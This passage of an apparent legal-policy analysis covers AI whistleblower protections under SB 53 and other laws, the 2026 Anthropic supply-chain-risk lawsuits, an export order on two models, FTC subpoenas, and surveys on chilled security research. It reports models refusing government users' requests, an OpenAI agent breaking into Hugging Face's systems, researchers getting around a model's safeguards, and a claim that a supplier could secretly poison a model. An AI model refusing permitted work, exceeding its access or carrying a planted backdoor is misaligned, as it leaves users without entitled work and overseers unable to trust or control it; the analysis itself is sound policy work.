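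Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, and must update them every month on any investigation. Directors and officers receive the reports every quarter, except those that accuse them. To use this channel, an employee needs only an honest belief that the company is creating a catastrophic danger. But the ban on retaliation protects only employees who have reasonable cause for their belief, so someone who honestly misreads the evidence could be left unprotected if their identity leaks.

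In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring developers to tell employees about their rights, but argues that its protections fall short. The attorney general's first annual summary of whistleblower reports is due in January 2027, so there are no official figures yet on how many employees have used the law.

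### An evaluator, a contractor and an engineer

Suppose a safety evaluator at a large developer finds that a new model can give expert help with making a biological weapon, and managers release it anyway. The evaluator is clearly a covered employee under SB 53 and can tell the attorney general, even if the release followed the company's framework exactly. If the same evaluator reported that a chatbot encourages suicidal users to harm themselves, SB 53 would protect the report only if it also revealed a violation of the act, because that danger, though serious, falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

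Now suppose a contractor made the discovery about biological weapons. SB 53 does not mention contractors, but its definition refers to "an employee" without specifying whose. Someone on the staff of an outside evaluation firm could borrow the argument that succeeded in *Lawson*, where the court held that the same two words covered a contractor's own staff. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. The developer would answer that the vetoed SB 1047 expressly covered contractors and unpaid advisers, so their absence from SB 53 looks deliberate. A freelancer might have a better argument, because California labour law generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hirer proves otherwise.

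Even if the contractor won that argument, the developer could decline to renew its agreement with the evaluation firm, which is not an employee under any reading. The firm might also dismiss the contractor to keep other clients.

An engineer who works on the developer's payment system is not a covered employee under SB 53. But if the company skips a safety test its framework requires, it violates SB 53, and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protects the engineer for reporting that violation to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 expressly preserves that right. If the company had run the test, seen an alarming result and released the model lawfully, the engineer would usually have no violation to report and so no protection under either law.

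| Person in California | Reports a violation of SB 53 to the state | Reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Protected | Protected |
| Contractor | Unclear | Unclear |
| Engineer on another team | Protected by section 1102.5 | Probably unprotected |

The arguments for the narrow definition are that safety staff are most likely to understand whether a danger is real, and that a company might share less information internally if any employee could take it to the government. But people outside the safety team sometimes see things its members do not, such as an order to hide test results from the safety team. A company can also influence whom the definition covers by deciding which jobs include responsibility for safety.

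### Protection in other states

Connecticut's act similarly distinguishes safety staff from everyone else. It forbids a developer to make or enforce a policy or contract that lets the company punish a whistleblower, but it does not directly forbid a manager to dismiss one when no such policy exists. A dismissed employee might therefore have to rely on Connecticut's general whistleblower law. The attorney general enforces the act, and the maximum penalty of $1,000 is trivial for a large developer.

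Michigan's bill covers more people, including contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks. But it protects only those who report, or are about to report, to a federal or state authority. It would also require developers to set up an internal reporting channel, and an employee who used only that channel could go unprotected, as Paul Somers did in *Digital Realty*. A worker would have 90 days to sue, and the maximum fine for retaliation would be $500.

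The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the attorney general. According to Cooley, the March 2026 amendments removed all of these protections.

New York workers lost less than this suggests, because section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects employees, former employees and many individual contractors. They may report a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", although they usually have to try to alert their employer before going to a public body. The engineer who saw an alarming but lawful release would therefore have better protection in New York than in California. Someone who read only the frontier AI laws would think the opposite.

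### Federal proposals

The July FRONTIER Act had no whistleblower protections. An employee could have reported an incident through its reporting system, which would have been open to the public, but the bill would not have stopped the employer from firing them for doing so. It would also have overridden some of the state duties whose violation SB 53 lets employees report. Representative Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, which would avoid that problem in California.

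The omission is surprising because the bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft with a separate title on whistleblowers. That title covered the whole AI industry rather than only frontier developers, and workers could not sign away their rights under it.

Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties had proposed similar protections in May 2025, in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Representative Obernolte, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, backed the House version. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to a regulator, to Congress or inside the company.

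A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not use contracts to make workers waive these rights or take their claims to private arbitration. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse with the FRONTIER Act on 3 January 2027 unless Congress acts first.

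The bill has no compute threshold, so all three people in the California example would probably qualify. But it would also reach far beyond the companies that build frontier models. An employee at a shop that uses AI to plan deliveries could bring a federal claim after an ordinary argument about safety, much as Sotomayor warned in *Lawson* that a babysitter could. A rule limited to catastrophic risk avoids many of those disputes, but employees then have to work out whether a danger is large enough to be covered before they speak.

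### EU law

The European Union relies on its general Whistleblower Directive, which has expressly covered violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The directive protects employees, former employees, self-employed contractors, unpaid trainees and people who work for a supplier. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true and concerns a breach of EU law. Once a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove it had another reason for its action. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so remedies vary.

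All three people in the earlier example would qualify if they reported a breach. The requirement of a breach also matters less in Europe than it would in California. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, so releasing a model despite an alarming test result may itself be a breach.

The directive sometimes protects people who go to the press, which SB 53 never does. It protects workers who do so after a report to officials has brought no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. Workers can also go to the press immediately if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that officials are likely to conceal the evidence. But the directive covers only information that people acquire through work. An independent researcher who finds a flaw from home has no more protection under it than under SB 53.

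### Confidentiality and trade secrets

AI companies commonly make employees sign confidentiality agreements, and almost everything a safety evaluator knows about an unreleased model could be a trade secret. SB 53 prohibits a developer from using a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting to the people the act lists. Suing an employee over such a report could count as illegal retaliation, although the act does not expressly mention lawsuits.

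SB 53 does much less for someone who speaks publicly. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and threatened to cancel their vested equity if they refused. It abandoned the practice after journalists reported it. SB 53 would now stop a developer from using such an agreement to block a covered employee's report to the attorney general, but not from using it to block a newspaper article. The act does not mention former employees, so it is unclear whether it covers someone who realises a document's significance only after leaving.

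A separate federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Contractors have this immunity too. But it does not clearly cover reports of dangers that break no law, which SB 53 protects when safety staff make them. An evaluator who told the attorney general about a lawful but dangerous release might therefore be protected from dismissal under state law but still have to fight a federal trade-secret claim. The immunity also covers only trade-secret claims, so a contractor outside SB 53 could still face a claim for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

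The EU whistleblower directive allows a worker to disclose a trade secret if the worker meets its conditions and reasonably believes that doing so is necessary to reveal a breach. It does not excuse a separate crime, such as hacking, that the worker committed to get the information.

Michigan's bill could make the problem worse, because one clause says that its whistleblower section does not permit disclosures that would impair the confidentiality of communications protected by "statute or common law." The drafters may have been thinking of conversations with lawyers, but the wording is broad enough for a company to argue that it also covers confidential messages about a model's safety tests. An employee would then have to litigate what the clause covers before getting to the retaliation claim.

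Secrecy can also limit what happens after a successful report. Under SB 53, the attorney general may pass a whistleblower's report to legislators or other agencies but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets. The report is exempt from California's public-records law. The exemption helps hide the employee's identity and any dangerous technical details. But if the attorney general does nothing, the public may never learn of the warning, and an employee who then takes it to a newspaper has no protection under the act.

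SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency. A developer could argue that a secrecy term in a military contract overrides the right of employees on that project to report to California's attorney general. If a report contained national defence information, the employee could also face prosecution under the Espionage Act, as Daniel Hale did.

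## Security and consumer laws used against AI developers in 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but the federal officials who acted against AI developers that year relied on older laws written for other purposes. In actions that each targeted Anthropic, the Defense Department used procurement statutes meant to prevent sabotage, the Commerce Department used export controls, and the Federal Trade Commission used its power over unfair and deceptive business practices.

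### The dispute over military uses of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks targets and fires without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account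 for what AI could do.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

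The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

On 2 March, the next business day, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, finished a four-page memo explaining why the company was a risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

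Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and challenges under one of them must go directly to an appeals court.

### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could plant malicious code in military systems. An analysis in Just Security describes it as a tailored power to protect the country's most sensitive military systems. The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power. Both require a written finding that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

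| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | To sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | To sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Feared result | Spying on, denying, disrupting or otherwise degrading the system's operation | Spying on, denying, disrupting or otherwise manipulating the product's operation |
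| Warning to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Court review | Federal trial court, but possibly none if the Secretary limits disclosure of the decision | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

The possible bar on court review did not stop the first lawsuit. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, Anthropic had several ways around the bar. The government also filed its whole record on the court's public docket. A more secretive official might have made the case harder to bring.

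### Why a California judge struck down the first designation

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, four weeks after the announcements. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

Lin first held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. The government's lawyers had argued that an "adversary" is any "opponent in a contest, conflict, or dispute". Lawfare pointed out that this reading would cover any supplier that argued over a contract. Lin thought the statute concerned covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

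Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The department's regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, whose job was research and engineering, wrote it instead. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his six identical letters discussed none. One such measure was to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

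Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and that the department tested each new version first. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same if they wanted to, so the argument came down to whether officials trusted Anthropic.

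Lin's most important finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Michael had written that the risk grew partly because Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government said it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin did not believe this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and recorded no supply-chain concern.

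Few plaintiffs who face the obstacles in *Armstrong* and *Nieves* have evidence this good, because officials rarely publish their reasons as Trump and Hegseth did. A developer would have far less evidence against an official who disliked it just as much but said nothing in public.

Lin also held that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no warning or chance to reply. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, which the Defense Department had labelled a "Chinese military company" without proper notice.

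The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary on the law firm Wiley Rein's website, Justice Department lawyers told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. They could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for a military system. But by then several law firms had warned clients to reconsider their ties with Anthropic, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it about the government's actions.

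Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier and did not order it to use Claude. She objected to the much broader punishment.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under section 4713 while it considered the case. The court contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, two of the three judges, Trump appointees Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports.

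On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Katsas's majority opinion presents a stronger case for the designation than Michael's memo did. Anthropic builds its restrictions into Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks and to follow a set of values, and Katsas noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation overseas. The department therefore could not be sure that Claude would do what the department needed.

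A commander whose model unexpectedly refuses an order may be no better off than one whose model an enemy has sabotaged, so this argument does not depend on Anthropic being disloyal. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Testing reduces this risk, but nobody can test every situation that might arise in a war.

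The government could also cite a sworn statement by Michael. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the military could call them in real time to request an exception to a restriction. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but it would have involved a private company in urgent military decisions.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by mentioning national security. But he argued that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses AI in war, but not Anthropic's managers.

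Katsas then had to fit these concerns into section 4713. Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, so it required some ill intent. Katsas disagreed, saying the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, he read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On that reading, a company that builds restrictions into its model does both.

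Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He held that the department had told Anthropic promptly about the exclusion and then given it a fair chance to object. The department had considered the company's objections and reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, and Anthropic challenged that decision too (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). On free speech, Katsas found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

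### How far the two rulings conflict

Both courts could be right about what the statutes mean, Lin about the first and Katsas about the second, because the wording differs. Only section 3252 uses the word "adversary", and "manipulate" is more neutral than "subvert".

The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin considered the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors, neither of which had much to do with whether Claude would work in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the department's exclusion of Anthropic from its own supply chain, a narrower action that is easier to explain as a sensible purchasing decision.

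The rulings are much harder to reconcile on motive. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same argument. Lin concluded that he was punishing a critic, while Katsas concluded that he was dealing with a supplier that would not accept his terms. They also viewed similar incidents differently. In one that Lin examined, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. Lin thought such incidents could not justify the government's response, whereas Katsas treated refusals and a dispute over an operation as good reasons for doubt.

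The rulings differed partly because the judges deferred to the government to different degrees. Lin said she owed the government deference on national security but still checked its explanation against its conduct, such as Michael's friendly email. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the department's judgment of the risk. The statute an official picks determines which court hears the case, so a company with a strong retaliation claim can win or lose depending on that choice.

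### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Henderson's dissent focused on the definition. She concluded from the neighbouring words and the legislative history that section 4713 covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Her method resembles Ginsburg's in *Yates*, while the majority's is closer to Scalia's in *Oncale*.

She also warned that, under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a limit on how its product works would pose a supply-chain risk if the department thought the limit unreasonable. Many ordinary software licences contain such limits. The majority answered that an official must still find that exclusion is necessary for national security, but judges who defer heavily to that finding will seldom reject it.

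On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November. The government had also appealed Lin's temporary order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

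If the September ruling stands, it could also affect open-source developers. Some publish model weights under licences that forbid military uses, and most train their models to refuse some requests. "Any person" is broad enough to include a volunteer project whose model a defence contractor has built into a product. The developer would have a better argument than Anthropic, because the contractor could remove the refusals by retraining the open model, which looks like a less intrusive measure. But a volunteer project would have to make that argument in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

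### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, nine days after the Pentagon reaffirmed its designation, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was available only to organisations that Anthropic had vetted, while Fable 5, a similar model with extra safeguards, was available to everyone else. In response, Anthropic shut down access to both worldwide that evening.

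The department acted through an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular product. Export rules usually apply to published lists of products, so companies can look up whether they need a licence. An "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without public comment or a hearing. The department used such letters in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China.

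An export order can also cut off American customers. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export even if it happens inside the United States, and a company that serves millions of people online does not know the nationality of each one. This is one likely reason Anthropic switched the models off for everybody.

The official concern was national security, after the Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. There is a good case for acting quickly, because if a model can help strangers attack computer systems and its safeguards have failed, every day of access may add to the damage. No federal AI law gave anyone the power to suspend access, and export control was one of the few tools that worked immediately. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic tightened its filters.

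The order was arguably disproportionate. By Anthropic's account, several weaker models could do the same routine work, and the government left those on the market. The shutdown also cut off Mythos 5's vetted users, some of whom were using it to repair software.

The order looks more like an overreaction to a real warning than retaliation against Anthropic. The government was fighting the company in two courts at the time, which gives some grounds for suspicion. But the warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, as Masnick noted on the technology site Techdirt in June 2026. Officials also ended the order once Anthropic had fixed the problem, which they would have had less reason to do if they mainly wanted to hurt the company.

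The lack of an outside check is worrying even if their motives were good. Congress exempted most export decisions from the ordinary rules on court review when it rewrote the export statute in 2018. Anthropic could have raised a constitutional claim, but 18 days is very little time to litigate one, and a startup with one model might lose its customers in that time.

Masnick also pointed out that some investors who had warned that the Biden administration wanted to shut down powerful models were now praising the Trump administration for doing so. People often judge a government power by who holds it, as these investors did, but the next administration will inherit it.

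### The Federal Trade Commission

Since 1938, federal law has forbidden "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The Federal Trade Commission enforces both rules against nearly every kind of business, so it can investigate an AI company without a new statute.

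In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. By the end of the month it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said that the investigation could be costly and might force it to change how it designs its models.

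These demands have a straightforward consumer-protection justification. Hundreds of millions of people use the two companies' products, often for private matters, and both companies advertise their safeguards. If those safeguards fail more often than the companies admit, customers have been misled. The commission cannot find out without internal records. The safety incidents were also real. An OpenAI agent, for example, broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. A subpoena is only a request for evidence. A company can ask the commission to narrow it, and if the company still refuses to comply, the commission has to go to court.

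This kind of scrutiny began before Trump returned to office. In 2023, under a Democratic chair, the commission sent OpenAI a long demand for records about false statements ChatGPT had made about people and about a leak of users' data.

Critics can reply that an investigation punishes a company even if it ends without charges, because the company has to pay lawyers and its executives lose time. The commission's independence is also in doubt. Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025. That August, a federal judge temporarily blocked the commission's demand for records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. An AI company could bring the same claim, but because the commission also subpoenaed OpenAI, Anthropic would find it harder to argue that officials singled it out.

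The commission's July 2026 draft statement on accuracy and bias in AI raises a different problem. In December 2025 Trump had ordered the commission to explain how the ban on deception applies to AI models, and when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The idea behind the order has some merit, because customers have a reasonable complaint if a company tells them its model is accurate but trains it to slant its answers.

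Whether a company's servers leaked data is a factual question, but people disagree about whether a model's account of immigration or abortion is biased. An official who dislikes the model's answers could call them inaccurate and investigate the developer for deception. Few duties in frontier AI laws concern the content of ordinary answers, so the argument about truthful outputs would give the commission little basis for overriding SB 53. A policy statement explains how the commission reads the law but does not bind the courts.

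Frontier AI laws may give the Federal Trade Commission more ways to use its existing powers. For decades it has treated companies that break their own published privacy policies as having deceived customers, and it could apply the same reasoning to the safety frameworks and transparency reports that California requires developers to publish. This could matter to small labs, which escape SB 53's main penalties, because the federal ban on deception has no revenue threshold.

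In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing tool with a feature for drafting product reviews. The commission argued that customers could use the feature to produce fake reviews in bulk. Two Republican commissioners dissented, partly because the case rested on what users might do with a tool that also had honest uses. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the feature. In December 2025 the commission, by then under Republican control, cancelled the settlement order, calling it an unnecessary burden on AI. Its treatment of Rytr had changed with its leadership, although the company had done nothing new in the meantime.

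### The record of the frontier AI laws themselves

No public lawsuit or fine under SB 53, Connecticut's act or the EU's rules for general-purpose models is known as of early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI, which is the kind of company legislators had in mind, denied the accusation.

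This clean record is only weak evidence that officials will use the laws fairly. The laws are new, and an attorney general may investigate for more than a year before suing. Incident reports are confidential, and California will not publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. The European Commission may also be slow. It opened a formal case against the social network X in December 2023 and took two years to issue its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

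The lack of cases could also mean that the laws are working well and companies are complying, or that officials are ignoring violations. The record is not yet sufficient to tell which explanation is correct.

### Would new powers be used the same way?

None of the 2026 actions depended on an AI safety statute, and they targeted large companies rather than open-source volunteers, researchers, whistleblowers or small labs. Applying their lessons to frontier AI laws therefore requires a further inference, and people draw opposite conclusions.

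One inference is that officials who stretched old laws would stretch new ones. Hegseth took a power meant to stop saboteurs and used it on a company that had openly refused a contract term, and an appeals court let him. A power to license or suspend models would be more dangerous in the same hands. Anthropic lost a customer in March, but under such a power it could have lost its whole business. When Lin asked the government's lawyers whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, they would not answer yes or no, which gave critics another reason to worry.

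These episodes can also be read as a result of Congress not having written a suitable law. Officials who feared that a model was dangerous, or thought its restrictions were unreasonable, had to make do with statutes about foreign spies and exports. A statute written for AI could define the danger, require evidence, set a deadline for a hearing and let a judge review the decision. The emergency powers in the July FRONTIER Act had safeguards of this type.

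The two supply-chain statutes offer a rough test of whether a set procedure protects companies. The procedure in section 3252 helped because Lin could identify several violations, such as the missing discussion of alternatives, without deciding what Hegseth was thinking. The procedure in section 4713 helped much less. Congress gave suppliers the right to a warning and a chance to respond, but let officials postpone both in an emergency, and Hegseth used that exception. Procedure therefore protects a company only if the exceptions are narrow and a court is willing to check whether an emergency exists. It did not prevent the first harm under either statute, because Hegseth announced his decision before completing the steps.

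Supporters of the second inference also have to explain why officials would use the new law. Unless Congress narrowed the older powers at the same time, an official could choose whichever statute had the fewest safeguards. The export letter would still be available, and faster than a hearing. But the older powers also weaken the first inference, because an official who wants to punish an AI developer already has several ways to do it. One more statute may add little to the danger unless it grants a power officials now lack, such as a general power to license models.

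Both inferences are weaker for the state laws. SB 53 does not let an attorney general order a model off the market or tell other companies to stop dealing with its developer. The attorney general has to sue and persuade a judge before a developer pays anything, whereas Anthropic had to persuade a judge to undo an action already taken against it.

The target's size also affects how much the public can learn about a threat. Anthropic hired a leading law firm, won a temporary order within four weeks and attracted 15 supporting briefs in the D.C. Circuit, from groups as different as retired military officers and Catholic theologians, but it still lost there. A small lab in the same position would probably have accepted the contract term, so there would have been no designation, lawsuit or public record of the threat.

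## Measured effects short of prosecution

Some effects of a law leave no court record. Researchers can look for them by asking people whether the law changed their plans, or by counting the products and websites that disappeared after it passed. Studies of older technology laws have found large effects with both methods, but few can show what would have happened without the law.

### Surveys of security researchers

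In 2015 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) brought together companies, researchers and civil liberties groups to study how people report software flaws. A working group from that process ran an online survey in 2016 that 414 researchers answered, about half of whom worked independently. NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports that 60 per cent named possible legal threats as a reason to hesitate before reporting a flaw.

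Most of them seem to have reported flaws anyway. Some 92 per cent usually reported flaws to the company or an intermediary, and only 4 per cent typically kept them to themselves. The working group had advertised the survey through the press and social media, and acknowledged that people with experience of reporting flaws were more likely to answer. The survey asked only about flaws that people had already found, so it missed anyone who was too worried to look.

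*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) examined whether legal concerns had kept security researchers from studying a target. The team emailed 1,369 people who had posted on security mailing lists and got 110 usable answers. To avoid prompting complaints about the law, they said only that they were studying the challenges researchers face, and they listed legal concerns among five possible reasons for avoiding a target. Over 38 per cent agreed that legal concerns had led them not to study something. Twenty-two per cent had received a legal threat, but only two people had been defendants in court.

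The answers depended heavily on the wording. When asked whether fear of legal action had stopped or changed a project, only about 26 per cent of the sample said yes. Yet a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had deterred them from a target. With a response rate of 8 per cent, the true figure could be well above or below either number. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer, which would raise the figures, but the survey would also miss people who have given up security research, because they no longer post on the mailing lists.

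The same study also tested how companies behave, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Two academics and two independent researchers wrote to 75 technology companies asking for permission to test a product. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues excluded exchanges that the researchers had ended and companies that might never have received the request. Among the rest, 13 of 33 companies approved the academics' requests, and two of 20 approved the independents' requests. Most companies ignored the independents. But two people are a very small sample of independent researchers, and the academics happened to write to more companies that already had a policy on reporting flaws (15 of 33, compared with three of 20).

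The newest survey, Doe and Whittaker's *Under Pressure* (2026), ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and covered 90 security researchers and 22 journalists. Fifty-two per cent of the researchers had received a legal threat. Because Doe and Whittaker advertised the survey as being about threats, this result does not show that threats have more than doubled since 2017. Among all respondents who had received a legal threat, 63 per cent did not retract or change their work. Some of the others said their employer had made the decision, or that they had no lawyer to defend them. Forty-four per cent of the whole sample said fear of threats had affected their work, but that figure includes fear of criminals, some of whom had threatened violence.

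Interviews can explain more than such short surveys about how a threat changes someone's work. Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, interviewed 36 British and American researchers about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who support researchers in legal trouble. Some researchers had abandoned projects, and others had found serious flaws but kept them secret. According to *Above the Parapets*, a summary by disclose.io, strangers had offered three of the researchers "life-changing money" for flaws they had not reported and for their silence. A law against hacking had therefore left some flaws unrepaired and given criminals or foreign governments a reason to approach the people who knew about them.

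*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that the researchers interviewed worried most about contract law, ahead of anti-hacking laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because testing a system often means breaking its terms of service. The study selected people who had experienced legal risk, so its interviews cannot show how common these concerns are.

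None of these studies compares researchers before and after a change in the law, such as *Van Buren* or the Justice Department's 2022 policy. They also count all deterrence as a loss, although some of it is desirable. A researcher who decides not to probe a working hospital system without permission may have made the right choice.

### Researchers who test AI models

Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey of AI researchers. The best-known account of their fears is a position paper that 23 researchers published in March 2024. They argued that AI companies' terms of service and account suspensions discouraged independent safety tests, and that some researchers feared legal action if they published. The paper gave no estimate of how many, and it came out before any American frontier AI law existed.

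The companies promised in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a follow-up brief by members of the same group, describes the results more than a year later as uneven. Some companies paid for reports of security flaws, but their terms still did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for threats to national security. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) adds that developers targeted some AI researchers over their work and told some to redact findings, but it does not count the cases.

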